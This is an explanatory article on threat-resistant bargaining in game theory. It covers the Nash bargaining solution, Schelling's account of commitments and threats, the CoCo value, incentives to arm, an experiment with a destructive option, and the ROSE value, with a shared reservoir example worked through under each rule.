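# Threat-Resistant Bargaining and Whether Predictable Policies Can Settle the Division of Resources

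## The bargaining problem, threats and commitments

Threat-resistant bargaining is a topic in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. It concerns parties who want the same resource and would waste part of it by fighting. The aim is to find a rule for dividing the resource that does not give anyone a larger share for being able to harm the others. Related work on commitment covers how one party can check that another will stick to a division, and whether parties who predict each other well still need a court to enforce their agreement. Both draw on a few ideas from the 1950s, mostly from the mathematician John Nash and the economist Thomas Schelling.

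### Feasible payoffs and the disagreement point

A bargaining problem consists of a set of feasible payoffs and a disagreement point. The feasible payoffs are all the pairs of utilities, one per party, that the parties could reach by agreement. Utilities measure how much a party values a result and need not be sums of money. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the parties get if they reach no agreement. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one or a few of the divisions the parties could agree on. As Kibris (2008) describes it, the researcher reduces a whole negotiation to the feasible set and the disagreement point. Such a model leaves out talk, delay and the order of offers, so a threat can matter in it only if it changes the set or the point.

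Most solutions pick a point on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which no party can gain without another losing. If two people have 100 to divide, (50, 50) is on the frontier and (40, 40) is not, because 20 is left over. But (100, 0) is on the frontier too, so efficiency alone does very little to determine who should get what. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, separates the efficiency side of bargaining from the "distributional" side, where more for one means less for the other, and studies only the latter. He finds no point between the two parties' limits where bargaining would naturally stop, because at any outcome in that range at least one party would have accepted less rather than lose the deal, and the other party knows it.

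Many of the results below assume transferable utility, meaning the parties can pay each other in a currency that both value at the same rate. They can then do whatever produces the largest total and use payments to divide it.

A party's maximin value is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. If the owner of a house can refuse every bid and go on living there, her maximin value and her payoff at the disagreement point both equal what the house is worth to her. If a bidder can burn the house down, the owner's maximin value falls below her disagreement payoff. She still has the house if talks fail and nobody does anything further, but she can no longer guarantee that she will keep it.

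### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived the solution that most later work starts from. His bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled, and fully informed of each other's preferences. He considers only cases where neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, which excludes threats like the one with the can of petrol. He measures each party's utility from the disagreement point, so both get zero if they don't agree. The feasible set is bounded, includes its edges, and is convex because the parties can agree to toss a coin between two deals.

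Nash then imposes three conditions. The parties do not settle on a point if some other feasible point is better for both. If they would choose a certain point from a large set of possibilities, they still choose it when the set shrinks around it. And if the set is symmetric, so that swapping the parties changes nothing, they get equal utility. Since a utility scale has no natural unit, the answer must not depend on the units either. Only one rule satisfies all of this: pick the point at which the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point is greatest. With payoffs u₁ and u₂ and disagreement point (d₁, d₂), the parties maximise

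(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

over the feasible points that leave neither below its disagreement payoff.

The proof begins by measuring utility from the disagreement point and choosing units so that the feasible point with the greatest product of utilities is (1, 1). No feasible point can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2, because some mixture of that point with (1, 1) would have a product above the maximum of 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If the parties were choosing from the square, efficiency and symmetry would give them (1, 1). Removing the points outside the feasible set leaves (1, 1) available, so they still choose it.

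Suppose two people are dividing a sum of 100. Each values money in proportion to the amount, and both get nothing if they fail to agree, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). If one gets x, the other gets 100 − x, and the product of their gains is x(100 − x). This product is 2,400 at x = 40, 2,500 at x = 50, and 2,400 at x = 60. It is largest at x = 50, so the solution is (50, 50).

The result depends heavily on the disagreement point. Suppose the first person has 20 to fall back on. The product becomes (x − 20)(100 − x), which peaks at x = 60. Lowering the second person's fallback to −20 instead has the same effect, since x(120 − x) also peaks at 60. A bargainer who expects Nash's rule to decide the split therefore has a reason to make failure worse for the other side. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations in which the parties choose threats as part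 of the game.

Equal gains are special to the case with money. In Nash's example, two people, Bill and Jack, can only barter. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. On Nash's numbers, Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. Each man's utility scale is arbitrary, so we can't compare the two gains and conclude that Bill did better. If both measure utility in a common currency, the solution gives them the same money profit.

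### Commitments

Nash worked out what ideal bargainers should expect. Schelling focused more on how a bargainer can shift the result in its favor, and he argued that giving up options can often help. A commitment is a restriction on a party's later choices that the party cannot undo, even when it would benefit from doing so.

His main example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants it for $16,000. The seller knows the buyer's valuation, so simply refusing to go higher would not be convincing. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now leave him worse off than if he bought nothing (by $2,000 at a price of $17,000, for example), so the seller can either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

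This works only if the buyer cannot get out of the bet. The seller might find the third party and offer them a modest sum to release the buyer, pointing out that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. Schelling notes that if everyone concerned can join the negotiation, the range of possible prices is as wide as before.

He also imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. Whoever first makes a firm offer wins, because the other side can only take it or leave it. But this works only if the other side learns of the offer before committing to its own. If people must bargain by letter, an offer binds its writer when signed but reaches the other party later, so two people may sign incompatible offers and no sale takes place.

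### Offers, warnings and threats

An offer is a proposal to make someone better off if they comply, and a threat is a proposal to make them worse off if they do not. Most disputes about what counts as a threat arise because these definitions don't specify what "better" and "worse" are relative to.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) draws a different distinction, between two kinds of statement that people do not usually distinguish. Someone who says he will fight if attacked, or cut his price if a competitor does, is only communicating his incentives, since he would do these things anyway. Schelling suggests calling this a "warning". He keeps "threat" for announcing an act that the speaker would have no reason to perform once the moment came, such as ramming a car that does not give way. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is therefore a warning, while telling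 him that you will shoot is a threat.

The difference matters because a warning is credible as soon as the other party understands the situation, whereas a threat needs a commitment behind it. The threatener never wants to carry out the threat, but he wants to be bound to do so, since he won't have to if the threat succeeds. If it fails, it no longer serves a purpose, and only the commitment still pushes him to act. Schelling observes that both sides would then like to undo the commitment but may be unable to cooperate in doing so.

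The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa held that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the victim more than the threatener. Schelling rejects this. If the victim believes that the threatener cannot back out, all that matters is whether the victim would rather give in than suffer the harm. A driver can therefore threaten to smash an old car with a new one, even though the driver of the new car would lose more.

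The victim has defences too, and most of them depend on timing. He can do what a threat would forbid, or commit himself to doing it, before anyone threatens him. He can make himself hard to reach, or become so visibly stubborn that nobody bothers to threaten him. Schelling stresses that stubbornness has to come before the threatener commits, because disbelief is of no use afterwards.

An ordinary commitment fixes what a party will do, while a threat fixes how it will respond to the other party's choice. A threat is part of a policy, which is a rule for what a party does in every situation, including how it responds to what it learns about the other's policy. "I never pay more than $16,000" is a policy, and so is "I ignore anyone who threatens me". When both parties choose policies and each can learn something about the other's, it is no longer obvious who moved first.

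### Promises and enforcement

A commitment can also bind a party to keep its side of a bargain. Schelling calls this a promise, and says the parties need one whenever an agreement leaves either of them an incentive to cheat. He points out that the law gives corporations the "right" to be sued. This right is useful because a firm that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money.

Lawsuits are one form of enforcement, which means that a third party or device penalizes people for breaking an agreement or prevents them from breaking it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of coercion, the standard justification for state enforcement is that punishing people who fail to keep agreements makes cooperation possible among strangers. Much of bargaining theory assumes enforcement. When Nash called a game cooperative, he meant, among other things, that the players'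 agreement is enforceable.

Without an enforcer, the parties have to rely on how the deal is structured. Schelling imagines two people who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money, and both can see this in advance. If they split the million into many small contributions and take turns, neither risks more than one instalment. This helps only if each can see what the other has paid, and often nobody can observe compliance directly. A politician who buys a vote in a secret ballot cannot check how the voter voted, so he may have to make the payment depend on whether he wins the election.

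### Ann, Ben and the reservoir

Two neighbours share a river. Ben controls a reservoir and Ann farms downstream. Ben can release water to her fields or keep it.

| Ben's choice | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 60 | 30 |
| Keep | 10 | 40 |

They can pay each other in money that both value at the same rate. Ben can also reduce Ann's payoff by up to 50 without reducing his own.

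If Ann says she will pay Ben to release the water, she makes an offer. If Ben replies that he will keep the water unless she pays, he gives a warning in Schelling's sense. He would keep it anyway, since keeping it brings him 40 and releasing it for nothing brings him 30. If he adds that he will also destroy 50 of her payoff unless she pays more, he makes a threat, because the destruction brings him nothing.

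This last case does not quite fit Schelling's account, in which the threatener would rather not carry out the threat. Ben is indifferent to carrying it out because he loses nothing from the damage. Both cases fit a slightly broader definition, in which a threat is a declared harmful action that a party would take only to change what the other party does.

Ann and Ben face three separate problems. First, they have to decide how to split the resources, and in particular whether Ben's ability to ruin Ann's harvest should raise the sum she pays him. Second, each needs a reason to believe the other will honour the agreement, since Ann might withhold the money after the water arrives, and Ben might take the money and then make a new demand. Third, each may misjudge the other. Ben may wrongly think that Ann gives in to threats, or Ann may refuse a demand because she wrongly thinks he is bluffing,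 and either mistake can lead to damage that one of them has to bear.

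## How threats change the split in standard solutions

According to the best-known solutions for two parties who can make binding threats, Ben's ability to ruin Ann's harvest should greatly raise the sum she pays him for water. Ben doesn't have to destroy anything to collect the extra money, because the split depends on what he could do if the talks failed.

### Nash's game of threats

Nash's 1950 solution starts from a disagreement point that the parties cannot change. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash let them choose it. Each party first commits to a threat, meaning what it will do if they fail to agree. Nash used the word for any fallback, even one that a party would choose anyway. The payoffs that result when both carry out their threats become the disagreement point. Each party, knowing both threats, then demands a payoff. If some feasible outcome satisfies both demands, each party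 gets what it demanded. Otherwise they carry out their threats.

Many pairs of demands are stable in this game. If two people are dividing 100 and one demands 70, the other can do no better than demand 30, and the same is true of 60 and 40. Nash therefore needed a reason to select one pair, and he argued for the one given by his 1950 solution. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, gave a stronger justification for this choice by developing a suggestion that Nash had made but not pursued.

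With transferable utility, it is easy to see which threats the parties will choose. Let M be the largest total they can reach together, and let d₁ and d₂ be their payoffs if both carry out their threats. Nash's rule divides the surplus over the disagreement point equally, so the first party gets

d₁ + (M − d₁ − d₂)/2 = (M + d₁ − d₂)/2

and the second gets (M + d₂ − d₁)/2. The first party gains half a unit whenever d₁ rises by one, and it gains exactly as much whenever d₂ falls by one. It therefore chooses its threat to make the difference d₁ − d₂ as large as possible, while the second party tries to make the same difference as small as possible. This is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and every finite game of this kind has a definite value that each side can secure by playing well.

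Nash's threats, like Schelling's, work only if the parties cannot back out of them. Abreu and Pearce extend their analysis to long relationships in which the parties can sign contracts, and they consider enforcing threats much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-off game.

### The CoCo value

Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, gave the solution a simple formula for the case of transferable utility. They call it the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. It comes from splitting each party's payoff into two parts:

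u₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/2 + (u₁ − u₂)/2

u₂ = (u₁ + u₂)/2 − (u₁ − u₂)/2

The average of the two payoffs is the same for both parties, so their interests in it coincide. The other part is a pure contest, since whatever it adds to one payoff it subtracts from the other. The CoCo value treats the parts separately. The parties cooperate to make the average as large as possible, and then adjust the equal shares by the value of the contest:

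CoCo₁ = ½ max(u₁ + u₂) + ½ val(u₁ − u₂)

Here val(u₁ − u₂) is the largest lead over the second party that the first can guarantee itself, whatever the second does. It is negative if the first party can only limit how far it falls behind. The second party gets the same expression with a minus sign in the middle. The contest is used only to calculate a payment, and the parties never actually play it.

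Kalai and Kalai illustrate this with two hot-dog vendors who must each choose between an airport, where customers buy 40 hot dogs a day, and a beach, where they buy 100. Vendors who pick the same place share its customers equally. The first vendor earns $1 per hot dog and the second $2. Together they earn the most, $240, when the first goes to the airport (earning $40) and the second to the beach (earning $200), so each starts with an equal share of $120. In the contest both choose the beach, where the first earns $50 and the second $100. Half of that $50 gap, $25, moves from the first vendor's share to the second's, so the CoCo value is $95 for the first and $145 for the second. The second vendor therefore pays the first $55 to stay at the airport.

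The contest seems harmless in this example because both vendors would choose the beach anyway if they failed to agree, since each earns more at the beach than at the airport when the other is at the beach. The formula does not require threats to be things the parties would do anyway, though, and the parties may well have options that they would use only to win the contest.

Nash, Howard Raiffa, and later Ehud Kalai and Robert Rosenthal each proposed a solution with variable threats, using different rules for dividing the surplus. Kalai and Kalai point out that with transferable utility these solutions all give the CoCo value, which also matches a solution that Reinhard Selten derived from axioms. So Ann could not protect herself by asking for Raiffa's rule instead of Nash's. In *Cooperative Strategic Games*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) characterise a version of the value for any number of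 players, in which every group competes against everyone outside it. They describe it as the economic worth of a player's position, including the player's ability to make threats.

### The reservoir with and without destruction

Ann has no moves of her own in the reservoir example, so only Ben's options matter. The largest total is 90, which they reach when Ben releases the water. If Ben cannot destroy anything, his best move in the contest is to keep the water, which leaves him with 40 and Ann with 10, a lead of 30. The CoCo value gives each of them half of the total, 45, then adds half of Ben's lead, 15, to his share and subtracts it from Ann's. Ben therefore gets 60 and Ann gets 30. To reach this split, Ben releases the water and Ann pays him 30.

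If Ben can also destroy up to 50 of Ann's payoff without reducing his own, he keeps the water in the contest and destroys the full 50, which leaves him with 40 and Ann with −40. Half of his lead of 80 is 40, so the CoCo value gives Ben 85 and Ann 5. Under this solution he still releases the water and destroys nothing, but Ann now pays him 55.

If Ben can destroy an amount D, his value is 60 + D/2 and Ann's is 30 − D/2, so each additional unit he can destroy moves half a unit from her to him. At D = 50, Ann gets 5, which is less than the 10 she would have had if Ben had kept his water and left her alone. She would still accept, because under Nash's assumptions she would get −40 if she refused.

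The formula does not distinguish Ben's warning that he will keep the water from his threat to destroy the harvest. Kohlberg and Neyman say that a group of players has an "effective threat" whenever it can guarantee itself a positive lead over everyone else. By that definition, Ben has one even before he gets any means of destruction, because he finishes 30 ahead by keeping his own water.

### The axiom that lets threats in

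Kalai and Kalai prove that the CoCo value is the only rule that meets six conditions:

- The parties' values add up to the largest total they could reach by sharing all their information.
- Adding a constant to a party's payoff in every outcome adds the same constant to its value.
- Removing one of a party's actions cannot raise that party's value.
- If a party gets strictly more than the other in every outcome, its value is at least as high as the other's.
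- Removing an action that merely duplicates some mixture of a party's other actions changes nothing.
- Giving a party less information cannot raise its value.

The last condition matters only when the parties have different information, so it is irrelevant to Ann and Ben's case. The third, action monotonicity, requires that a party is never worse off for having more options. The reservoir example shows how the proof depends on this seemingly mild condition.

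Suppose Ben has no choices. His sluice gate has jammed shut, and a burst pipe is destroying 50 of Ann's harvest, so he gets 40 and she gets −40. Ann can press a button that would instead give Ben 85 and herself 5. Ben finishes 80 ahead of her whether or not she presses it. The conditions on constants and on strictly higher payoffs therefore imply that his value exceeds hers by at least 80. Since the two values add up to 90, Ben gets at least 85.

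Next, someone repairs the gate and the pipe, so Ben can release the water or spare the harvest. By action monotonicity, these new options cannot lower his value, so he still gets at least 85. Finally, Ann loses her button. Losing an option cannot raise her value, and the total is still 90, so Ben still gets at least 85. A parallel argument guarantees Ann at least 5. These guarantees add up to 90, so the split must be exactly 85 for Ben and 5 for Ann, which is the CoCo value.

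The questionable step is the repair, which gives Ben control of the pipe. While the pipe is broken, Ann has good reason to press the button, because otherwise there will be a flood that nobody can stop. After the repair, the flood happens only if Ben wants it, and he wants it only because Ann might press the button to avoid it. Many people would find it natural to accept a loss to prevent an accident but not to accept one under extortion, and action monotonicity rules out this response.

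The axiom is also hard to reconcile with the case of Schelling's house buyer, who does better after giving up the option of paying more than $16,000. One argument for the axiom is that if extra options could lower a party's award, people would have a reason to hide or destroy useful options before going to an arbitrator. But by Kalai and Kalai's theorem, any solution that disregards Ben's destructive power, such as the ROSE value, must give up at least one of the six conditions.

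### The cost of arming

A party that expects the CoCo value to decide the split should buy destructive power whenever a unit of it costs less than the half unit of payoff it is worth. Suppose Ann and Ben can each pay 15 for the means to destroy 50 of the other's payoff. They make the purchase before they bargain and cannot recover the money.

| Who arms | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
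| Neither | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Only Ben | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Only Ann | 40 | 35 | 75 |
| Both | 15 | 45 | 60 |

Each party gains 10 by arming, whatever the other does. If both arm, their threats cancel out in the contest, the payment for water returns to 30, and they have wasted a third of the total. The CoCo value is efficient once the parties' options are fixed, but it can encourage them to spend heavily on changing those options beforehand.

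*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) studies whether the choice of bargaining solution affects this waste. In its model, two agents claim the same piece of land. Each also owns other land and divides its human capital between guns and productive labour. Labour and land produce "butter", which both agents consume. The agents cannot sign an enforceable treaty to limit their guns, a difficulty related to the commitment problem that scholars use to explain wars.

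Once they have armed, the agents could fight for the land, and the winner would take all of it. More guns give an agent a better chance of winning. But extra land adds less and less to production, so both agents would rather have a certain share than gamble on winning all of it. They divide the land peacefully instead, under a rule they knew when they bought their guns.

Anbarci and colleagues compare three rules. An agent's threat payoff is what it can expect from fighting, and its ideal payoff is the most it could get while leaving the other agent no worse off than in a fight.

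- Split-the-surplus gives both agents the same gain over their threat payoffs.
- Equal sacrifice makes both agents fall short of their ideal payoffs by the same amount.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution picks the efficient point on the straight line from the pair of threat payoffs to the pair of ideal payoffs.

When the agents are identical, they buy the most guns under split-the-surplus, fewer under Kalai–Smorodinsky, and the fewest under equal sacrifice. Each ends up with half the land in all three cases, so the extra guns bring them nothing and leave less labour for butter. Both agents are therefore best off under equal sacrifice and worst off under split-the-surplus. This ranking holds for a broad class of production functions, but it does not measure the waste.

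This is because one more gun affects its owner's share differently under each solution. Under split-the-surplus, a gun directly raises its owner's claim, while both agents share the loss from a smaller surplus. Under equal sacrifice, threat payoffs affect the division only through the ideal payoffs. A gun still helps its owner by lowering the rival's ideal payoff, but it also lowers the owner's ideal payoff because it uses labour. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, the incentive to add a gun is a weighted average of the incentives under the other two solutions.

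Anbarci and colleagues conclude that norms against threats can have real effects even where everyone arms, because they make the division less sensitive to force. They suggest that the same reasoning applies to lawsuits, with legal costs in place of guns. The conclusion is weaker for agents who differ. In simulations with very unequal agents, split-the-surplus and Kalai–Smorodinsky were never best for both agents, and sometimes no rule was.

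The finding also does not help Ann and Ben, because it depends on diminishing returns to land, which make the Pareto frontier curve. When utility is transferable, the frontier is a straight line, so all three rules divide the surplus equally and create the same incentive to arm. To reduce the waste in that case, the parties would need a rule that limits which threats count.

### An experiment with a destructive option

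People may not bargain as these models assume. Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024), in *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*, had 742 online participants bargain in pairs over 100 tokens. Each pair had 60 seconds to exchange proposals and could not otherwise communicate. The experimenters ruled out an exact 50–50 split so that people would have to negotiate. If a pair did not agree, each player received a disagreement payoff. Both players knew these payoffs in advance, and the payoffs changed over the 11 rounds. In some rounds they added up to more than 100, so the pair earned more in total by not agreeing.

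In the baseline version, neither player could do anything further. In a second version, player B could respond to a failed negotiation by pressing a "nuclear" button, which cut A's payoff to zero and B's to 9. In a third version, B had to activate the button before using it, and A saw a flashing red frame on the screen if B activated it during the talks. Partners were anonymous, and A did not learn until the end of the experiment whether B had used the button. B therefore could not build a reputation, and pressing the button always reduced B's payoff, so a player who cared only about money would never have pressed it.

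About 15% of the B players pressed the button at least once anyway, though more than 97% of the encounters ended without destruction. B players used it more often after a failed negotiation when A stood to lose a lot and they had little to lose. The most common reasons they gave were retaliation (29%), curiosity (26%) and anger (22%). Participants expected destruction to be considerably more common than it was.

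The button reduced the pairs' combined payoffs by about 3% when it was simply available and by 3.7% when B could activate it as a signal. Heinicke and colleagues also score efficiency on a scale where 0% is the worse outcome for the pair, whether that is agreeing or not agreeing, and 100% is the better one. Average efficiency was 84% in the baseline, 57% with the button, and 53% with the signal. Fear of the button produced more deals only in rounds where a deal destroyed value. The agreement rate in those rounds rose by 10 percentage points with the button, a difference on the edge of statistical significance, and by 24 points with the signal.

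B players got somewhat better terms when they reached a deal, but destruction and bad deals kept their earnings over all rounds no higher than in the baseline. A players lost 2.5 tokens on average in the version without the signal. The signal did work on stubborn opponents, who raised their offers by about 8 tokens after B activated the button.

The CoCo value implies much larger effects in some rounds. In one case, A gets 60 and B gets 30 without a deal, and B's value is 35 if there is no button. The button lets B finish 9 ahead instead of 30 behind, which raises B's value by 19.5 tokens to 54.5. In the experiment, B gained only 1.8 tokens without the signal and 6.7 with it, while A lost 7.4 and 9.8. When the disagreement payoffs were reversed, B was already 30 ahead without the button, so the button should have been of no use to B, and B did not gain from it.

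So the pattern across the rounds resembles the theory, but the gains are far smaller. This doesn't refute Nash's account, which assumes that the parties cannot back out of their threats. Player B could not make that commitment, because B was still free not to press the button after activating it. The experiment is better evidence about people who have a means of harm but are not committed to using it, and having it seems to have helped them little. Heinicke and colleagues caution that their participants were not professional negotiators and got the button by chance, and that real destructive options can involve much higher stakes.

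### The case for letting power count

Kalai and Kalai write mostly for an arbitrator who wants an efficient and fair outcome, and they do not claim that the CoCo value describes how people bargain. They note that games with contracts and commitments usually have many equilibria. Parties in such a game need a way to settle on one, and a rule with a simple formula can serve as a focal point.

Esteban and Sákovics (2008), in *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict*, make a more direct case for solutions that reflect power. They follow Thomas Hobbes, who held that a social agreement must be acceptable to everyone involved, including those who would do well without it. On this view, a theory of the agreements people can actually reach should take the distribution of power as given. Esteban and Sákovics think moral criticism should be directed at the initial conditions that gave one party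 its power, not at the resulting bargain.

In Esteban and Sákovics's example, two siblings inherit ten euros. If they fight over the money, lawyers and other costs consume seven, the stronger sibling gets two, and the weaker gets one. Nash's solution gives each sibling what they would get from fighting plus half of the seven euros saved, for totals of 5.5 and 4.5. Esteban and Sákovics object that the stronger sibling's advantage should not disappear when the siblings divide the seven. The siblings can first agree to take two euros and one euro respectively, which leaves a smaller dispute over the rest. If they fought over that, the stronger would again expect twice as much as the weaker, so they can extend the agreement in the same proportion. Repeating this until nothing is left gives the stronger sibling 6⅔ euros and the weaker 3⅓.

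A solution that ignored the stronger sibling's power altogether might well fail in practice, because he would rather fight than accept less than two euros. But this argument depends on what a party can obtain for itself through conflict, so it supports Ben's destructive threat much less well. If Ben refuses to deal and carries out the threat, he ends up with 40, the same as if he had kept the water and left the harvest alone. A solution that disregards the threat offers him 60.

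Ben might still turn down the 60 if he can bind himself to the threat and expects Ann to give in and pay 55 for the water instead of 30. He has no reason to turn it down if he knows that she never pays more because of a threat. Whether a party with a strong threat will accept a solution that ignores the threat therefore depends on what that party believes about the other's policy.

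## The ROSE value, a solution that ignores destructive threats

Even if Ann and Ben agree to ignore his power to ruin her harvest, they still have to choose among the rules that ignore it. The ROSE value gives Ann 50 and Ben 40 whether or not he can destroy anything. ROSE stands for Random-Order Surplus Extraction, and a party's ROSE value is the average of what it gets over all the orders in which the parties could move. Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer, proposed it on the forum LessWrong in a long mathematical post that has not been peer-reviewed.

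### The destruction game

Diffractor defines threat resistance by comparing a game with a modified version of it, the destruction game. Each party i keeps its original actions. Alongside whichever action it takes, it also chooses an amount dᵢⱼ of party j's payoff to destroy, anywhere from zero up to a fixed cap Dᵢⱼ. Destruction costs nothing, and parties can destroy their own payoffs too. If party j would have received uⱼ in the original game, it now receives

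uⱼ − (d₁ⱼ + d₂ⱼ + … + dₙⱼ)

A solution is threat-resistant if it gives every party the same value in the destruction game as in the original game, for every game and every set of finite caps. The caps can be unequal, so it isn't enough for equally strong threats to cancel out. The CoCo value fails this test because it moves half a unit from Ann to Ben for each unit he can destroy.

This definition covers only harm that happens regardless of what the victim does. It excludes conditional threats, which cause harm only if the victim makes particular choices, and the ROSE value offers less protection against those.

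In an earlier post, *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor argues that action monotonicity is the one to give up of the conditions behind the CoCo value. The example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent gets out of the way. If someone installs a wheel, the opponent can demand that this driver swerve some of the time.

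### When only one party can act

The reservoir example belongs to the simplest class of games to which the ROSE value applies. Ben can act, and Ann can only pay him.

The earlier post explored a different solution. It sets the disagreement point at what the parties would do if talks failed and each looked after its own payoff, then splits the gain from a deal equally. Ben would keep the water and leave the harvest alone, so the disagreement point is (10, 40). A deal adds 40 to the total, so Ann gets 30 and Ben gets 60. Ben's power to destroy the harvest makes no difference, as long as he doesn't destroy things for no benefit.

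One problem with this solution is that there are often many such disagreement points in games where both parties act, and the post found no principled way to choose among them. Another is that tiny changes in what a party wants can cause large changes in the split. Suppose Ben can also flood Ann's fields, which would leave her with −40, and flooding is worth 39.99 to him. If talks failed, he would still prefer to keep the water, so he gets 60. If flooding were worth 40.01, he would flood the fields instead, and his share would jump to about 85, so he would gain a lot by coming to value flooding slightly more.

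Under the ROSE value, Ann pays Ben just enough to make the best joint outcome as good for him as his favourite option. If M is the largest total they can reach, then

Ben gets max u(Ben)

Ann gets M − max u(Ben)

Ben's favourite option is worth 40 to him and the largest combined payoff is 90, so he gets 40 and Ann gets 50. He earns 30 by releasing the water, and Ann pays him 10. Destroying her harvest would not raise his best payoff or the largest combined payoff, so it cannot change the split. If flooding became worth 40.01 to him, Ann would pay him one cent more.

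The ROSE value also removes the incentive to arm. If Ben spends 15 on the means to destroy 50 of Ann's payoff, he ends up 10 better off under the CoCo value but 15 worse off under the ROSE value.

### The uniqueness proof

Diffractor proves that when one party acts and the other can only pay, no other rule satisfies these five axioms:

- **Maximin dominance:** each party gets at least its maximin value.
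- **Threat resistance:** the power to destroy payoffs at no cost changes nothing.
- **Redundancy invariance:** adding an action that duplicates something a party can already do changes nothing.
- **Pareto optimality:** the parties' values add up to the largest total they can reach.
- **Action monotonicity for the party that acts:** this party never gains by losing options.

The proof starts from an invented game and turns it into the real one. In the invented game, Ben can release the water, which gives Ann 60 and himself 30, or press a button that gives Ann 50 and himself 40. Ann can guarantee herself 50 by paying Ben nothing, and Ben can guarantee himself 40 by pressing the button. Maximin dominance therefore entitles Ann to at least 50 and Ben to at least 40. Since only 90 is available, they get exactly those amounts.

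Next, suppose Ben gains the power to destroy any amount of either payoff, up to a large cap. Threat resistance keeps the values at 50 and 40.

If Ben also has the option of keeping the water, for payoffs of 10 to Ann and 40 to himself, redundancy invariance implies that this option changes nothing, because he could already produce these payoffs by pressing the button and destroying 40 of Ann's payoff. The same is true of any other real option that gives Ann less than 50, including ruining the harvest. None of them gives Ben more than 40, so he can reproduce them by pressing the button and destroying the right amounts.

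Finally, we remove the button and the extra destructive power, leaving Ben with only his real options. He has lost options, so by action monotonicity he gets at most 40. But he can still keep the water, so by maximin dominance he gets at least 40. His value is therefore 40, and Pareto optimality gives the remaining 50 to Ann.

The argument works for any payoffs. Anyone who accepts threat resistance but dislikes the result has to reject one of the other four axioms. The equal split described above, for example, violates action monotonicity. If Ben gained an option worth 41 to him and 49 to Ann, he would choose it if talks failed. No further gain would then be available, so his share would fall from 60 to 41, giving him a reason to hide or discard the option.

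### When both parties can act

If both parties can act, the ROSE value averages over two imaginary versions of the game. In each version, one party leads and the other follows. The leader chooses an action, or a set of probabilities for choosing among actions. Left alone, the follower would respond in whatever way is best for itself. The leader instead pays the follower just enough to choose the response that gives the largest total. The most the first party can extract by leading is

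S₁ = max over party 1's actions of [max(u₁ + u₂) − max u₂]

where both maxima inside the brackets are over party 2's responses. The follower then makes an offer of its own. It promises the leader S₁ for taking part in the best joint plan, which may require a different action from the leader, and keeps the rest. The leader ends up with S₁ and the follower with M − S₁. Averaging over both orders gives

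ROSE₁ = ½M + ½(S₁ − S₂)

ROSE₂ = ½M + ½(S₂ − S₁)

The formula resembles the one for the CoCo value, but it compares how much each party could extract by leading, not how far ahead each could finish in a contest. A leader gains nothing by destroying 50 of the follower's payoff, because the follower will accept 50 less but the total also falls by 50. A follower gains nothing by destroying the leader's payoff either, since this does not improve the follower's own best response.

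In the reservoir example, Ann extracts 90 − 40 = 50 if she leads. If Ben leads, Ann has no choice of response, so the total minus her payoff is his own payoff, which is at most 40. The formula gives Ann 45 + 5 = 50 and Ben 45 − 5 = 40, matching the simpler rule.

Kalai and Kalai's hot-dog vendors, who earn $1 and $2 per hot dog, provide an example in which both parties act.

| | $2 vendor at airport | $2 vendor at beach |
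|---|---|---|
| **$1 vendor at airport** | $20, $40 | $40, $200 |
| **$1 vendor at beach** | $100, $80 | $50, $100 |

The $1 vendor's payoff comes first in each cell. If the $1 vendor leads, it chooses the beach. The $2 vendor would follow it there and earn $100, but going to the airport instead would raise their total from $150 to $180, so the $1 vendor can extract $180 − $100 = $80. If the $2 vendor leads, it also chooses the beach. The $1 vendor would follow it there and earn $50, but their total would be $240 if the $1 vendor went to the airport, so the $2 vendor can extract $240 − $50 = $190.

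The ROSE value is thus $120 − $55 = $65 for the $1 vendor and $175 for the $2 vendor. The $1 vendor still goes to the airport, as under the CoCo value, but receives $25 for it instead of $55. So threat resistance does not always favour the party with less to gain from a fight. The new formula changed the split even though neither vendor was relying on a destructive threat.

The follower must see the leader's probabilities but not the action that results. Diffractor credits Alex Mennen with a game that shows why. Ann and Ben each choose heads or tails. Ann wins 1 from Ben if they match and loses 1 if they don't. She can also pass and win 0.5. If each follower could see the leader's actual choice, Ann would pass when leading and win 0.5. When following, she would copy Ben and win 1. Ben's value, the average of the two cases, would be −0.75, even though he can limit his loss to 0.5 by tossing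 a coin in secret. If Ann sees only his probabilities, he can toss the coin when he leads, and his value becomes −0.5.

The assumption that followers respond selfishly is harder to defend. A follower might adopt a policy of punishing the leader unless the leader gives in, the leader might adopt a policy of ignoring such policies, and so on. If two drivers in Chicken both refuse to yield to anything they regard as a threat, they crash. Diffractor stops this regress at the lowest level, where one party acts and the other responds, on the grounds that neither is yet trying to extort the other. This is a choice about which games should determine the split and does not show that real parties would behave this way.

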